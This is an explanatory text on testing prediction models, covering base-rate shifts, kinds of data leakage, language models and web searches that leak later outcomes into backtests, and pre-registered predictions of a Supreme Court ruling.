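In this invented example, a model predicts whether a court will rule for the applicant. Applicants win 70% of the cases in the years used to build the model, but 55% of later cases. The model is also worse at identifying both wins and losses on the later cases.

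| | Random test set, same years | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of wins | 70% | 55% |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 80% |
| Specificity | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy of model | 77.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy of always predicting a win | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| Model's lead | 7.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Share of error removed | 25% | 26% |

The model's accuracy falls by 11 points and the constant rule's by 15, so the model's lead grows even though the model has become worse. The share of the constant rule's error that the model removes hardly changes. With its old sensitivity and specificity, the model would have been 73.75% accurate on the later cases and removed 42% of the constant rule's error. The change in the mix of cases accounts for 3.75 points of the fall, and the model's own decline accounts for the other 7.25. A reader needs the model's sensitivity and specificity for both periods to separate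 these two effects.

If the later test has 1,000 cases, the 95% interval for the model's lead is 8.0 to 15.0 points.

If applicants had won only 45% of the later cases, the constant rule, built on past data, would still predict a win every time and be right 45% of the time. Forecasting the old rate of 70% for every later case in the table gives a Brier score of 0.27, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. A model can look skilled against that baseline just by adjusting to the new rate, so the most recent year's rate is a tougher test.

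### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan divide leakage into eight kinds. The table restates them, with a judgment on whether a split by date would prevent each one.

| What goes wrong | Example | Does a split by date prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers score the model on its training cases | Most of the patients behind the 90% triage score in Lille | Yes |
| They fill in missing values or balance the data before splitting it | Artificial leavers modeled on employees in the test set | No, unless they process the past data separately |
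| They choose the inputs by looking at all the cases | Keeping the ten facts that best match outcomes in the whole file | No, unless they choose on past data alone |
| The same case is in both sets | One patient with two record numbers | Not always |
| An input gives away the outcome | Blood-pressure drugs used to predict high blood pressure | No |
| Test cases are older than training cases | Training on 2015 and testing on 2010 | Yes |
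| Related cases are in both sets | Two tissue samples from one patient | Not always |
| Test cases differ from the population in the claim | Leaving out borderline cases of autism | No |

A date split reliably prevents only two of the eight. Benchmarks for the European Court of Human Rights, for example, can test on later years and still use an account of the facts that the court wrote for the judgment itself.

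Some leaks are hard to spot without the code. Kapoor and Narayanan found leaks in four civil war papers. One had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. This method estimates each missing value from similar rows, so a training row can pick up information from the test set. Two other papers had misused a dataset with gaps already filled in, and the fourth had used inputs that stood in for the outcome.

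The leaks helped logistic regression too, but they helped the complex models more because those models overfit accidental patterns more easily. After the corrections, logistic regression performed about as well as the complex models, even though political scientists had designed those regressions to explain past wars, not to predict new ones.

By May 2024, a running list on the website of Princeton's project *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers with leakage in 30 fields, more than double the 294 in the 2023 paper. Of these, 156 are legal papers from Medvedeva and McBride's review. The total grew mostly because reviews covered more fields, so the increase doesn't show that leakage is becoming more common. The total is probably an undercount, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. It also depends on what counts as a leak. Kapoor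 and Narayanan's 2022 draft had 329 papers, including all 62 in a review of radiology research, but the later list includes only 16 of those 62.

### Language models that may know the outcome

A language model learns from web text, which may report the outcome it is supposed to predict. Researchers often *backtest* these models by asking them to answer past questions as if the outcomes were still unknown. Splitting test cases by date then depends on the model's *training cutoff*, the date of the latest text it should have seen.

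A model may have information from after its developer's stated training cutoff. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the model's answers indicated no later knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to November 15, a date officials had not announced until November 8. They concede that this may have been a guess, because in October the press had discussed a visit. Later information can also come from feedback that developers collect for further training after the stated cutoff, or from recent facts they add to a chatbot's standing instructions.

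The release date is a safer limit, since a model whose weights are fixed can't have learned about later events. Stillwell and Harrington's Supreme Court test meets this standard, because all four of its models came out before the 2025 term opened. The drawback is that newer models had come out by the time the term's results were in.

The usual check for memorized outcomes compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Much better scores on the earlier questions are supposed to indicate leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied a similar check to five leading models, using only questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have seen the answers, yet four of the five did significantly better on the older half of their questions. The largest gap was 0.061 in Brier score.

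This is probably because a model knows more about the months near its cutoff, and its knowledge goes stale afterward. When Zhang and Stadie scored all five models on questions from the same period, the gaps collapsed. They also prove that scores alone can't separate this legitimate knowledge from leakage. If a model averages a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, leakage could account for none of its apparent skill or almost all of it, and more questions would not narrow that range.

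A faint memory is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie model leakage as a pull toward the true answer:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where w runs from 0 (no memory) to 1 (the full answer). The gap between forecast and outcome shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, and the Brier score by that factor squared. Suppose an honest forecast gives 60% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.16. With w at 0.5, the forecast is 80% and the score is 0.04, so half the pull gives three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. The benefit is largest for surprising events that got a lot of press, so a model's most impressive backtest results are the ones to suspect first.

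One of Zhang and Stadie's methods for estimating leakage compares a model with an older one whose training cutoff precedes all the questions. In an invented example, the new model's Brier score is 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the older model scores 0.17 and 0.19. The older model can't have memorized any answers, so its rise of 0.02 reflects harder questions or staler knowledge. The new model's score rises by 0.08, so the estimated leakage is the extra 0.06. Adding this to its score on the earlier questions gives 0.18, slightly worse than the older model's 0.17. The method assumes that, without leakage, timing would affect both models' forecasts equally, and it overestimates leakage if the older model is too weak.

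Their other method checks for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because without leakage a model's knowledge should fade gradually. Both methods detected leakage that the researchers had planted in models. Among leading models, they found a clear sign of leakage at the cutoff in one and no significant leakage in five others that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. The methods could still have missed small leaks.

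### Searches that return later pages

Many AI forecasters also search the web, and testers rely on the search engine's date filter to hide later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested these filters on about 390 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages dated before each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question, and had a language model grade how much each page revealed about the outcome.

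| Questions with at least one page that had | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major later information | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had old publication dates but newer text. A missile test database dated 2017 listed launches through 2023. A 2016 article about North Korea had nothing new in its main text, but a link beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so filtering by the page's date would have missed it.

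El Lahib and colleagues then had the language model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no search, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that held major later information or the answer. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The model's Brier skill score against that baseline was 3% with clean pages and 57% with the leaked ones, so nearly all of its skill came from leakage. Each of the 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. The same model graded the pages for leakage and made the forecasts, but its grades matched human ones fairly well.

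Removing leaky pages doesn't remove every clue, because search engines also use later information to rank old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the city's virology institute were prominent, although it became world famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. They suggest simpler search methods that don't use later information. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of the web saved at the time, though they didn't test how well that works.

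The choice of questions can leak answers too. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, which would have happened in 2026. A forecaster who knows that the test took place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because a "yes" could not have been settled yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers this way. Their remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the test date. Questions written later from news stories are also suspect, because the news mostly reports things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers were more than 80% accurate.

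### Predictions published in advance

Publishing a prediction before the outcome avoids all of these problems, because nobody can train on or search for a result that does not exist yet. The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* reported three legal AI products' predictions for *Chatrie* on June 17, 2026, twelve days before the ruling. The writers explained that once the court had ruled, nobody could easily tell whether a "prediction" had drawn on the opinion or on commentary about it. They also printed the full prompt and each predicted vote, so anyone can score the predictions.

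NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) lists how each justice voted. Two products wrongly put Brett Kavanaugh in the dissent and the third wrongly put Amy Coney Barrett in the majority, so each got eight of the nine votes right. Predicting that all nine justices would vote to reverse would have got six right, as would predicting that the three liberal justices would vote to reverse and the six conservatives to affirm. The products did better than both simple rules on votes, but this was one case with one run per product.

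A published prediction can be hard to score. The justices vacated the lower ruling and sent the case back, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment*. Scorers usually count that as a reversal, but the forecaster should state that rule before the decision. The products' reasoning suggested that the court would require closer judicial supervision of the warrant's later steps. The majority left the warrant's validity to the lower court, and only a separate opinion by Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, focused on that supervision.

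A vendor could also publish dozens of predictions and advertise only the correct ones. To prevent that, the forecaster should name all the cases in advance and report every result. The choice of cases also matters. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, run with *The Economist*, invited people to compete with language models at predicting upcoming rulings. It covered several of the term's most consequential cases, so its results would not show how well people or models predict the rest of the docket.

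### What later cases cannot show

A test on later cases from one place doesn't show how a tool will perform elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study in which models trained to find pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did not perform as well on another's, because the hospitals produced their images in slightly different ways. The first Epic sepsis model's performance also varied widely between hospitals in one network. A developer who plans to sell to new hospitals should leave some hospitals out of training and test the tool on later cases from those hospitals.

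A test on old records also can't show what happens once people act on the predictions. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would get worse without help, and staff treat them all and prevent 15 of the 30 from getting worse. The records will show a PPV of 15%, though it would have been 30% if nobody had acted. If the developer retrains the model on those records, it will underestimate the risk to similar patients. Researchers can separate the model's errors from its effects by hiding the alerts for a random share of patients, as MetroHealth did, although some of the hidden alerts might have helped.

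When an outcome is rare, a test set contains few examples of it. One of the civil war papers without leakage reported an AUROC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the simpler ones it was reported to beat. Nine of the 12 papers they checked gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

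Even hundreds of test cases may depend on a single event. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2024 answering questions about US politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would allow for either party winning the presidential election, but a reckless one could assume a winner, answer every question accordingly, and have a roughly even chance of beating the honest one by a wide margin. If enough forecasters enter a benchmark, the top scorer may well be someone who guessed the election correctly. That luck would be much harder to repeat on a second test starting from a date when a different event was in doubt.
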